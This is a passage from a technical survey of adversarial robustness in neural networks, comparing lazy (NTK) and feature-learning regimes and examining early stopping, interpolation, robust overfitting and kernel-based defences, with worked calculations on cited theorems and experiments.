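#### Does a lazy network inherit sensitivity from its start?

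Dohmatob and Bietti also analyse the linearised network with its initial function included. They conclude that the test error stays the same but the two sensitivities add up:

$$\mathbb E\,\mathfrak S(f_{\text{lazy}})^2\approx\mathbb E\,\mathfrak S(f_{\text{NT}})^2+\mathbb E\,\mathfrak S(f_0)^2.$$

This cannot be right for the trained network as a whole. With at least as many units as inputs, the test error is zero, so the network computes the target and has the same sensitivity as the target. The proof calculates the sensitivity of the correction that training adds to the initial function. That correction includes a term that cancels the initial function, so it is more sensitive than the trained network. The simulations, with 450 input coordinates and a million training examples, agree with the formula, perhaps because they also measured the sensitivity of the correction.

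Their appendix on random features gives a more reliable account. It trains the output weights from a random start with a penalty $\lambda$ on how far they move, which serves as a stand-in for stopping after a time proportional to $1/\lambda$. Along a direction in which the matrix of feature correlations has eigenvalue $u$, the fraction of the initial output weights that remains is

$$\frac{\lambda}{u+\lambda}.$$

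Without a penalty, none of the initial function remains, so the random initialisation does not affect the result. With a penalty or early stopping, part of the initial function remains and makes the network less accurate and more sensitive.

A lazy network can inherit adversarial sensitivity from its random initialisation when data is limited or training stops early. Early stopping, the usual remedy for overfitting, avoids fitting noise but preserves more of the initial function. A fair test of whether fixed features cause vulnerability therefore needs both early stopping and a network whose initial output is zero.

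### Early stopping from a zero start

Hou and colleagues analyse this combination. Their networks are infinitely wide ReLU networks with mirrored initialisation, or finite ones wide enough to behave the same way. The training labels are $Y=f^*(X)+\xi$, where $\xi$ is random noise and the inputs are spread over the unit cube $[0,1]^d$. They define the adversarial risk of a fitted function $\hat f$ as

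$$R_A(\hat f,f^*)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\big|\hat f(x')-f^*(X)\big|^2\Big],$$

where $x'$ must stay inside the cube. At $r=0$ this is the ordinary squared error. The attacker moves the input, but the correct answer stays at its original value, so even the true function has a positive risk unless it is constant.

They first work out how low this risk can be for any method. If the target has smoothness $s$, which roughly counts how many derivatives it has, the best achievable worst-case risk is of order

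$$r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+d}}.$$

No method can avoid either term. The first comes from the attack, since a target of this smoothness can itself change by about $r^{\min(1,s)}$ over a distance $r$. The second is the usual error from learning from $n$ noisy examples.

Lazy networks reach this rate when $s>d/2$ and gradient flow stops at a time of order $n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$. The proof uses the equivalence between the kernel's natural measure of complexity and a standard measure of smoothness. Stopping at this time keeps the complexity bounded on average, so the fitted function cannot vary sharply over short distances. For this class of problems, networks with fixed features can therefore achieve the best possible rate without training on adversarial examples.

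### What interpolation does to robustness

If training continues until the network fits every noisy label, the risk grows without limit. Hou and colleagues prove that with normally distributed noise,

$$R_A(\hat f_\infty,f^*)\ge D\log(nr^d),$$

where $D$ is a constant, provided that $nr^d$ grows without limit as data accumulates. Up to a constant, $nr^d$ is the number of training points within distance $r$ of a test input. The fitted function passes through all their labels, so an attacker can move the input to the one with the largest error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the largest upward error averages about 0.75 among 100 neighbours and 1.16 among 10,000. The risk therefore grows slowly, but it never stops growing.

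A second theorem gives the same kind of bound for all times later than $n^{1+6/d}$, so the damage begins well before training ends. For $d=5$, $s=3$ and 400 examples, with all constants set to 1, the best stopping time is about 26 and the guaranteed damage starts at about 530,000. The theorems do not determine what happens between those two times.

The problem may not show up in ordinary test error. Hou and colleagues also study a kernel from earlier work that adds very narrow spikes to the NTK. The resulting function fits every noisy label, but its ordinary error goes to zero as data accumulates because a random test input seldom lands on a spike. An attacker can search for the spikes, so the adversarial risk still diverges.

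In experiments on a noisy sine curve, a five-dimensional version of it, and medical data with ten variables, the adversarial risk first fell and then rose during training. It rose sharply on the one-dimensional sine curve but levelled off at a higher value on the other two datasets. A network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on ten points, showed the same pattern and ended with sharp peaks at the noisy points. Averaging predictions over randomly shifted inputs, after discarding extreme values, kept the risk stable on the sine curve but worked poorly on the other datasets.

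The proof of the first divergence theorem uses only the fact that the function passes through the noisy labels. It does not depend on the kernel, so the same bound applies to a feature-learning network that interpolates those labels. This failure is therefore evidence about overfitting and does not help us choose between fixed and learned features. Hou and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training makes NTK networks less robust, so early stopping is still needed when training against attacks.

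### Why the rate says little about images

The optimal rate describes how error changes as the number of examples grows and the dimension stays fixed. For MNIST's 784 pixels, the condition $s>d/2$ requires the target to have more than 392 derivatives. A function that jumps from one class label to another has smoothness below 1/2. Even if the target had two derivatives, the data term in the optimal rate would be $n^{-4/788}$. At 60,000 examples, the size of MNIST's training set, this factor is about 0.95, so the rate guarantees almost no benefit from the data.

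The rate also leaves out constants that may depend on the dimension. If a network's gradient has length $\sqrt d$, an attack of size $r$ changes its output by about $r\sqrt d$, so the squared change is about $d\,r^2$. For any fixed $d$ this is a constant times $r^2$, which matches the optimal rate for a smooth target. Yet an attack of size $1/\sqrt d$ changes the output by about 1, enough to flip many predictions. A network can therefore match the optimal rate and still have the kind of fragility that Wang and colleagues describe. Hou and colleagues leave the case where the dimension grows with the data as an open problem.

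The divergence result is just as hard to apply to images. For $nr^d$ to exceed 1 at $r=0.5$ and $d=784$, the training set would need more than $10^{236}$ examples. A small ball around an image usually contains no other training image, so an attacker can't just move to a neighbour with a bad label. Interpolation may still do harm in another way, since Donhauser and colleagues (2021), cited by Hou and colleagues, found that it can reduce robustness in high-dimensional regression even without noise.

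### Which evidence survives

The table shows how removing the initial function and preventing overfitting affect the main evidence that kernels are fragile.

| Evidence | With a zero initial function | With overfitting prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy-network theorem of Wang and colleagues | no longer applies | still applies |
| Diverging risk in Hou and colleagues | still applies | no longer applies |
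| Tsilivis and Kempe's attacks computed from the kernel | still succeed | probably still succeed |
| ReLU kernel on 100 clusters | still fails at 0.16 | still fails at 0.16 |

The kernel attacks are the best remaining evidence from real images, since they succeeded even with the initial function subtracted. Early stopping would probably help only partly, because many of the functions the kernel fits first are fragile but improve accuracy on new images. A direct test would be to train standard and mirrored networks on the same images, stop each at its best validation accuracy, and compare their critical radii.

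The cluster example is more artificial, but it rules out random initialisation and overfitting as causes for its own data. The calculation leaves out the initial function, and all the labels are correct. Early stopping cannot help either, because the label vector is an eigenvector of the kernel matrix. Stopping early therefore only multiplies the predictor by a positive number, which does not move its decision boundary. The ReLU kernel fails at a radius of 0.16 at every stage of training.

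Allen-Zhu and Li's lower bound for their kernel would survive as well, if its proof can be corrected.

Fixed features can therefore be fragile even without random initialisation or overfitting. But the quadratic kernel's features are also fixed, and on the same clusters it withstands perturbations of up to 0.71. The remaining evidence suggests that ReLU tangent kernels are vulnerable on particular data, not that fixed features are vulnerable in general.

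## Does robustness require the features to change?

On clustered data, a quadratic kernel withstands large perturbations without learning any features, but only because its fixed features suit the clusters. Nobody knows in advance which features would suit photographs. Even on ten-digit MNIST, Tsilivis and Kempe could not get both accuracy and robustness by selecting from a fixed kernel's functions. But adversarial training makes image classifiers fairly robust. It could do this by changing the features or only how the network combines them.

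### What adversarial training does to the tangent kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe trained a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, once on clean images and once against PGD attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. They recomputed the tangent kernel throughout training, using the perturbed images in the adversarial run. In both runs the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed down. It rotated further in the adversarial run, but after a few epochs it almost stopped rotating and growing, while the kernel in the clean run kept growing and ended up orders of magnitude larger.

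The kernel from adversarial training also had more of its weight on its 20 largest eigenvalues, and the matching eigenvectors rotated substantially. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the network learned new robust features and relied on them more. This conclusion depends on the top eigenvectors being the robust ones, which they had tested only for fixed kernels.

In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022), Loo, Hasani and colleagues found the same two stages in ResNet-18 networks. Clean and adversarial training produced different kernels, each of which settled within about 30 epochs. When they switched a network from clean to adversarial training halfway through, its kernel changed again, though much less than at the start. This fits feature purification, in which most feature learning happens during clean training. The kernels' top eigenvectors looked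 like noise before training, showed faint edges after clean training, and resembled recognisable classes after adversarial training.

Loo and colleagues found that the eigenvalues were more evenly spread after adversarial training, while Tsilivis and Kempe found them more concentrated. Both could be right, because Tsilivis and Kempe square the eigenvalues, which gives the largest ones more weight, while the measure used by Loo and colleagues also counts a long tail of small ones.

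### Reusing frozen features

Adversarial training clearly changes the features, but robustness may not depend on the change. To find out, Loo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 normally, froze its tangent features at the weights $\theta_t$ it had reached, and trained a linear model on them:

$$f(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)\cdot(\theta-\theta_t).$$

The output of this model starts at zero, so the first stage of training affects it only through the features. If the first stage is skipped, the model is a lazy network without its initial function. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 4/255:

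| Frozen features | Training of the linear model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | clean | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| Random starting weights | adversarial | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| After clean training | clean | 85.1% | 41.4% |
| After clean training | adversarial | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| After adversarial training | clean | 79.7% | 55.5% |
| After adversarial training | adversarial | 81.2% | 57.5% |

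Ordinary adversarial training, with nothing frozen, reached 81.6% on clean images and 51.8% under attack.

With random features, adversarial training did no better than guessing among the ten classes. This suggests that robustness on CIFAR-10 requires learned features, at least for this architecture. But the random features also gave poor clean accuracy, so they may not be useful for classification of any kind, robust or not.

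The best result came from features learned on clean images. If this result holds, a network needs to learn features to become robust, but it can learn them without adversarial training. Because the tangent features cover every layer, training on them is equivalent to making small changes to all the weights. The result therefore suggests that small changes can make a network trained on clean images robust. Feature purification predicts something similar, but the result is hard to reconcile with Li and Li's theory, in which clean training barely learns the robust features.

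There are reasons to doubt the 76.2%. It is 24 points higher than ordinary adversarial training achieved, and about 15 points higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's larger ResNet-34 at the same budget. Loo and colleagues warn that PGD was designed for ordinary networks and may not work well on linearised ones. This is a real concern with ReLU networks because their tangent features depend on which units are on, so the linear model's output jumps slightly whenever a perturbation switches a unit. PGD uses the input gradient, which does not include these jumps, so it may miss part of a perturbation's effect. Attacks that use only the model's outputs would help to settle this.

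Attacks on the linear model with random features did not transfer to fully trained networks. The kernel at initialisation therefore seems a poor guide to the weaknesses of ordinary networks, although Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel attacks worked well on lazy ones. The attacks that transferred best to cleanly trained networks came from the kernels of roughly the first 15 epochs. Loo and colleagues suggest that a network keeps some of the fragility of these early kernels. This would explain why ordinary clean training gave little or no robustness even though its final features supported 41.4% robustness.

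### Lazy and ordinary training at equal accuracy

Loo and colleagues also compared lazy and ordinary training from the same weights. They trained a network adversarially for ten epochs, then continued training on clean images using either a linear model on the frozen features or ordinary gradient descent. In both cases they subtracted the starting output.

| Second stage, on clean images | Kernel distance moved | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
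|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 0 | 81.7% | 62.1% |
| Ordinary training, learning rate 0.0001 | 0.014 | 82.1% | 45.0% |
| Ordinary training, learning rate 0.01 | 0.029 | 82.2% | 44.4% |

The clean accuracies are within half a point, so a difference in ordinary error cannot explain the 17-point gap. At face value, letting the features change during clean training made the network much less robust. However, twice as much kernel movement made almost no further difference, which would be odd if that movement were the cause. PGD may again be underestimating how vulnerable the linear model is. The comparison also starts from adversarially trained features, so it does not show the effect of feature learning from random weights.

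Wang and colleagues' experiments with lazy balls of different sizes start from random weights, but they cover only zeros and ones, and the networks in larger balls also trained for longer. Researchers could isolate the effect of the regime by varying the output scale of one architecture from lazy to rich, with a zero initial function. They would need to retune the learning rate at each scale, stop every network at the same clean accuracy, and attack with both PGD and gradient-free methods.

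### When only a few directions matter

There is also a theoretical reason to expect learned features to help. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, study regression tasks in which the target depends on only $k$ hidden directions among $d$ input coordinates:

$$\mathbb E[y\mid x]=g(u_1\cdot x,\dots,u_k\cdot x).$$

Like Hou and colleagues, they measure robustness by the adversarial risk, but they limit the $\ell_2$ length of the attacks and use the observed target $y$ instead of the true function.

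Their first theorem assumes that the target and the $k$ relevant coordinates are independent of all the others. Averaging the output of any predictor $f$ over the irrelevant coordinates then gives a predictor that depends only on the relevant ones and whose adversarial risk is never higher than that of $f$.

In the proof, an attacker perturbs only the relevant directions. The dependence of $f$ on the irrelevant directions then only adds noise to its predictions, and averaging removes the noise. The averaged predictor ignores the irrelevant directions, so an attacker gains nothing by perturbing them.

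For example, let $y=u\cdot x$ with standard normal inputs, and suppose a model has learned $u\cdot x+0.5\,v\cdot x$, where $v$ is an irrelevant direction perpendicular to $u$. The ordinary squared error is 0.25. With a budget of 1, the attacker can change the output by $\sqrt{1.25}\approx1.12$, and the adversarial risk is about 2.4, compared with 1 without the second term.

Random hidden units respond mostly to irrelevant directions. With $d=100$, a random weight vector typically has only about a tenth of its length along $u$, so the output weights have to cancel the response to the other directions. A network that learns $u$ avoids the need for this cancellation.

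Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues therefore propose training in two phases. Clean training first finds the relevant directions, then adversarial training fits only the output weights. The number of examples needed for the second phase does not depend on $d$. For a polynomial of a single direction with normally distributed inputs, the total number of examples grows roughly in proportion to $d$. All of this growth comes from the clean phase, so in this sense robust learning is about as easy as ordinary learning.

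They tested the idea on networks with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units. Adversarial training reached a lower adversarial risk when the first layer came from clean training than when all the weights started at random, even though every step used new data. Adversarial training therefore seems worse than clean training at finding the right direction.

The theory proves that learned features make robustness easy to achieve, but not that fixed features must fail. It also depends on clean training finding all the relevant directions. If Li and Li's theory applies, the first phase would miss directions that the second phase needs.

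### Proofs that lazy adversarial training can work

Other theorems show that adversarial training can make a network robust without leaving the lazy regime. Gao, Cai and colleagues proved the first in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019). They showed that, in a wide enough network, adversarial training comes close to the lowest robust training loss available near the starting weights.

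This is useful only if a robust network exists there. Gao and colleagues assume that the tangent kernel can represent a function whose output stays close to the correct label under every allowed perturbation of each training input. They point out that many tangent kernels can approximate any continuous function. But the required weight changes, and therefore the required width, may grow exponentially with the input dimension.

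Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, replaced this assumption with an explicit construction:

$$f^*(x)=\sum_i y_i\,q(x_i\cdot x).$$

Here $q$ is a polynomial that is close to 1 when $x$ is very similar to the training input $x_i$, and close to 0 otherwise. The construction works if the training inputs are far enough apart. Suppose that they have length 1, that any two are at least $\delta$ apart, and that the attacker can move an input by at most $\rho$. A perturbed copy of $x_i$ then has an inner product of at least $1-\rho^2/2$ with $x_i$, and at most $1-(\delta-\rho)^2/2$ with any other training input. The difference between these bounds is

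$$\frac{\delta(\delta-2\rho)}{2},$$

and $q$ has to fall from 1 to 0 within it. A narrower gap requires a polynomial of higher degree, and so a wider network.

The required width is polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of training inputs, $\varepsilon$ is the target loss, $\delta$ is the distance between the two closest inputs, and $\gamma=\delta(\delta-2\rho)$. With 50,000 inputs, a target loss of 0.1 and $\rho=0.05$, inputs spread out at random have a $\delta$ of about 1.22, and $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$ is about 14,000. If the two closest inputs are only 0.3 apart, it is about $10^{95}$.

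Both results apply only to the training set. The function $f^*$ would output almost zero on a new image that does not closely resemble any training image, so it could be robust on the training data but useless for classifying such images.

Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, proved that lazy adversarial training with early stopping approaches the lowest robust test loss any function can achieve. The result holds for two-class tasks with any data distribution, even one with noisy labels. However, the lowest achievable loss may still be high, and the proof requires a perfect attack at every training step, which nobody knows how to compute efficiently.

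The guarantee is also far from useful at practical sizes. One of its error terms is proportional to $d/\sqrt n$, which is about 3.2 for MNIST before multiplying by a factor for the complexity of the target, whereas a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.69.

### Why these proofs do not contradict the lazy-network theorem

These results seem to conflict with the proof by Wang and colleagues that a single gradient step fools every network in the lazy ball. However, that proof relies on the large input gradient of the random initial function, and each of the other papers makes the initial function zero or very small:

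| Result | What it guarantees | Treatment of the initial function |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, two-layer networks | low robust training loss | paired units with opposite signs cancel it |
| Zhang and colleagues | low robust training loss | an extra output factor of $1/m^{1/3}$ shrinks it |
| Li and Telgarsky | robust test loss close to the best possible | an output factor that falls as data grows shrinks it |

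The networks' weights also move further than the lazy ball allows. The ball limits each weight vector's movement to $C_0/\sqrt m$. With the starting weights on the same scale, Zhang and colleagues allow a distance of $R/m^{1/6}$, where $R$ depends on the data. With a million hidden units, the two limits are $C_0/1000$ and $R/10$. Both shrink to zero as the width grows, so the linear approximation becomes accurate under either limit. Wang and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't cover every network that is lazy in the usual sense.

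The dimension matters for a similar reason. The gradient of the initial function grows as $\sqrt d$, so weight changes within a ball of fixed $C_0$ cannot cancel it in high dimensions. A ball whose $C_0$ grows with $\sqrt d$ might contain networks that do cancel it, and those networks would still be lazy if the width were much larger than $d$. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that adversarial training succeeded once weight vectors could move slightly more than $25/\sqrt m$.

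Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, raise a different objection to the lazy-network theorem, which is that it assumes all inputs have length 1 and real inputs do not. This objection is weak because the theorem's network has no biases, so rescaling an input does not change its predicted class. The assumption only means that perturbations are measured relative to the input's length.

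Robust lazy networks can exist, but there is disagreement about how much width and data they need. If the proof of Allen-Zhu and Li's lower bound for tangent kernels can be corrected, it would mean that for some data, no polynomial width is enough.

Robustness also requires more capacity from every kind of model. Gao and colleagues measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. A class that can fit any labels on $n$ well-separated points needs a VC dimension of at least $n$, and some networks can do this with about $n\log n$. Fitting the labels robustly requires a VC dimension of order $nd$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels, and with all constants set to 1, $nd$ is about 47 million and $n\log n$ is about 660,000.

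### Prolonged adversarial training with fixed features

Robust accuracy on new images often peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, which researchers call robust overfitting. Fu and Wang argue that a lazy network trained adversarially for long enough becomes the network that clean training would have produced.

To make the problem solvable, they replace the fixed attack budget with gradient flow that runs for a fixed time $S$ at a rate $\eta_i$. They also assume that the input gradient stays at its starting value. With squared loss and a single output, let $r_i=f(x_i)-y_i$ be the error on a clean training input. The attack then increases this error to

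$$r_i\,\exp\!\big(\eta_i S\,\|\nabla_x f_0(x_i)\|^2\big).$$

Adversarial training therefore acts like clean training that gives some examples more weight. The weights affect how fast the network fits each example, but training still ends only when every clean error is zero. With a fixed kernel, only one function reachable from the starting point fits all the labels, so adversarial and clean training end at the same function.

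This explanation depends on modeling the attack as gradient flow on the squared loss. When the network fits an input exactly, the gradient of that loss is zero, so the attack does not move the input. An ordinary PGD attack often starts from a random nearby point, where the loss may be higher, and can still find harmful perturbations. The benefit of adversarial training may therefore disappear less completely than the theory predicts.

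Fu and Wang also developed Adv-NTK, a method that directly optimises the part of the solution that adversarial training affects. They report that it makes infinitely wide networks about as robust as adversarially trained finite-width networks. Fixed features can therefore support at least some robustness on real images.

One explanation of robust overfitting also involves feature learning. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trained 60 robust models of each architecture and looked for training images that all of them misclassified. It found almost 9,000 for the small MobileNet-V2 and about 1,600 for a much larger network. According to its theory, a network that lacks a robust feature for such an image memorises the image's noise instead, and this noise eventually outweighs the robust features the network has learned.

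### Building robustness into a kernel

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, train kernel machines adversarially without having to search for perturbed inputs. They let the attacker perturb the feature vector $\phi(x)$ by any vector of length up to $\delta$. The worst squared error then has an exact formula,

$$\big(|y-f(x)|+\delta\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\big)^2,$$

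where $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ is the length of the weight vector that defines $f$ in feature space. Minimising this favours functions with small weights, much like ordinary ridge regression.

The formula also limits the damage from ordinary attacks, because a small change to the input can move the features only so far. For the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2)$, where $\gamma$ now sets the kernel's width, a feature budget of $\delta$ covers every input perturbation of length up to

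$$\sqrt{\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{2}{2-\delta^2}}.$$

With $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, this is about 0.07. (The paper prints $\delta$ instead of $\delta^2$, which would give 0.23, but the larger value does not follow from its own definition of feature distance.)

The method of Ribeiro and colleagues keeps the features fixed, so it gives robustness guarantees without feature learning. These guarantees are useful only if a function with small weights fits the data. When the kernel suits the task badly, an accurate function needs large weights, so the penalty on large weights forces a choice between accuracy and robustness.

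### Robustness that appears during clean training

Some networks become more robust without adversarial training. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026), Humayun and colleagues showed in 2024 that robustness can appear long after accuracy on new data has stopped improving. They observed this "delayed robustness" in several architectures, including ResNets and a small language model.

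A ReLU network is linear within regions of its input space, and its units switch on or off at the boundaries between regions. Humayun and colleagues counted how many boundaries cross a small neighbourhood of each data point. During training, the number fell, rose and then fell again, and robustness appeared during the second fall.

Fahradyan and colleagues attribute the second fall to massive activations, a handful of hidden values that grow far larger than the rest. They prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, a large enough activation pushes a data point away from every boundary. To test this, they set the largest activations to zero in trained networks. In a small vision transformer, the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations lowered it only to 38.8%.

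However, removing the massive activations also lowered the transformer's clean accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, so its predictions may have become less stable because the network was damaged. Distance from the switching boundaries also does not guarantee robustness, since a tiny perturbation can fool a linear classifier, which has no such boundaries. The perturbation budgets were also small, at 0.03 on MNIST, compared with 0.25 in the early attack by Goodfellow and colleagues.

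Delayed robustness also seems to conflict with the theorems on clustered data, under which long clean training produces a fragile network. Those theorems cover two-layer networks on idealised data, so both findings could hold in their own settings.

Dense Hopfield networks can also be robust after ordinary training, if they store prototypes instead of separate features. These networks recall stored patterns by moving from an input towards a state of lower energy. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* trains one such network on data generated by another, and derives an exact formula for its robustness. The weights adapt to the data whether the network stores prototypes or separate features. One plausible reason for the difference in robustness is that a prototype overlaps strongly with the whole input, so the prediction depends on one large signal, whereas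 a prediction from separate features adds up many small signals that an attacker can shift all at once.
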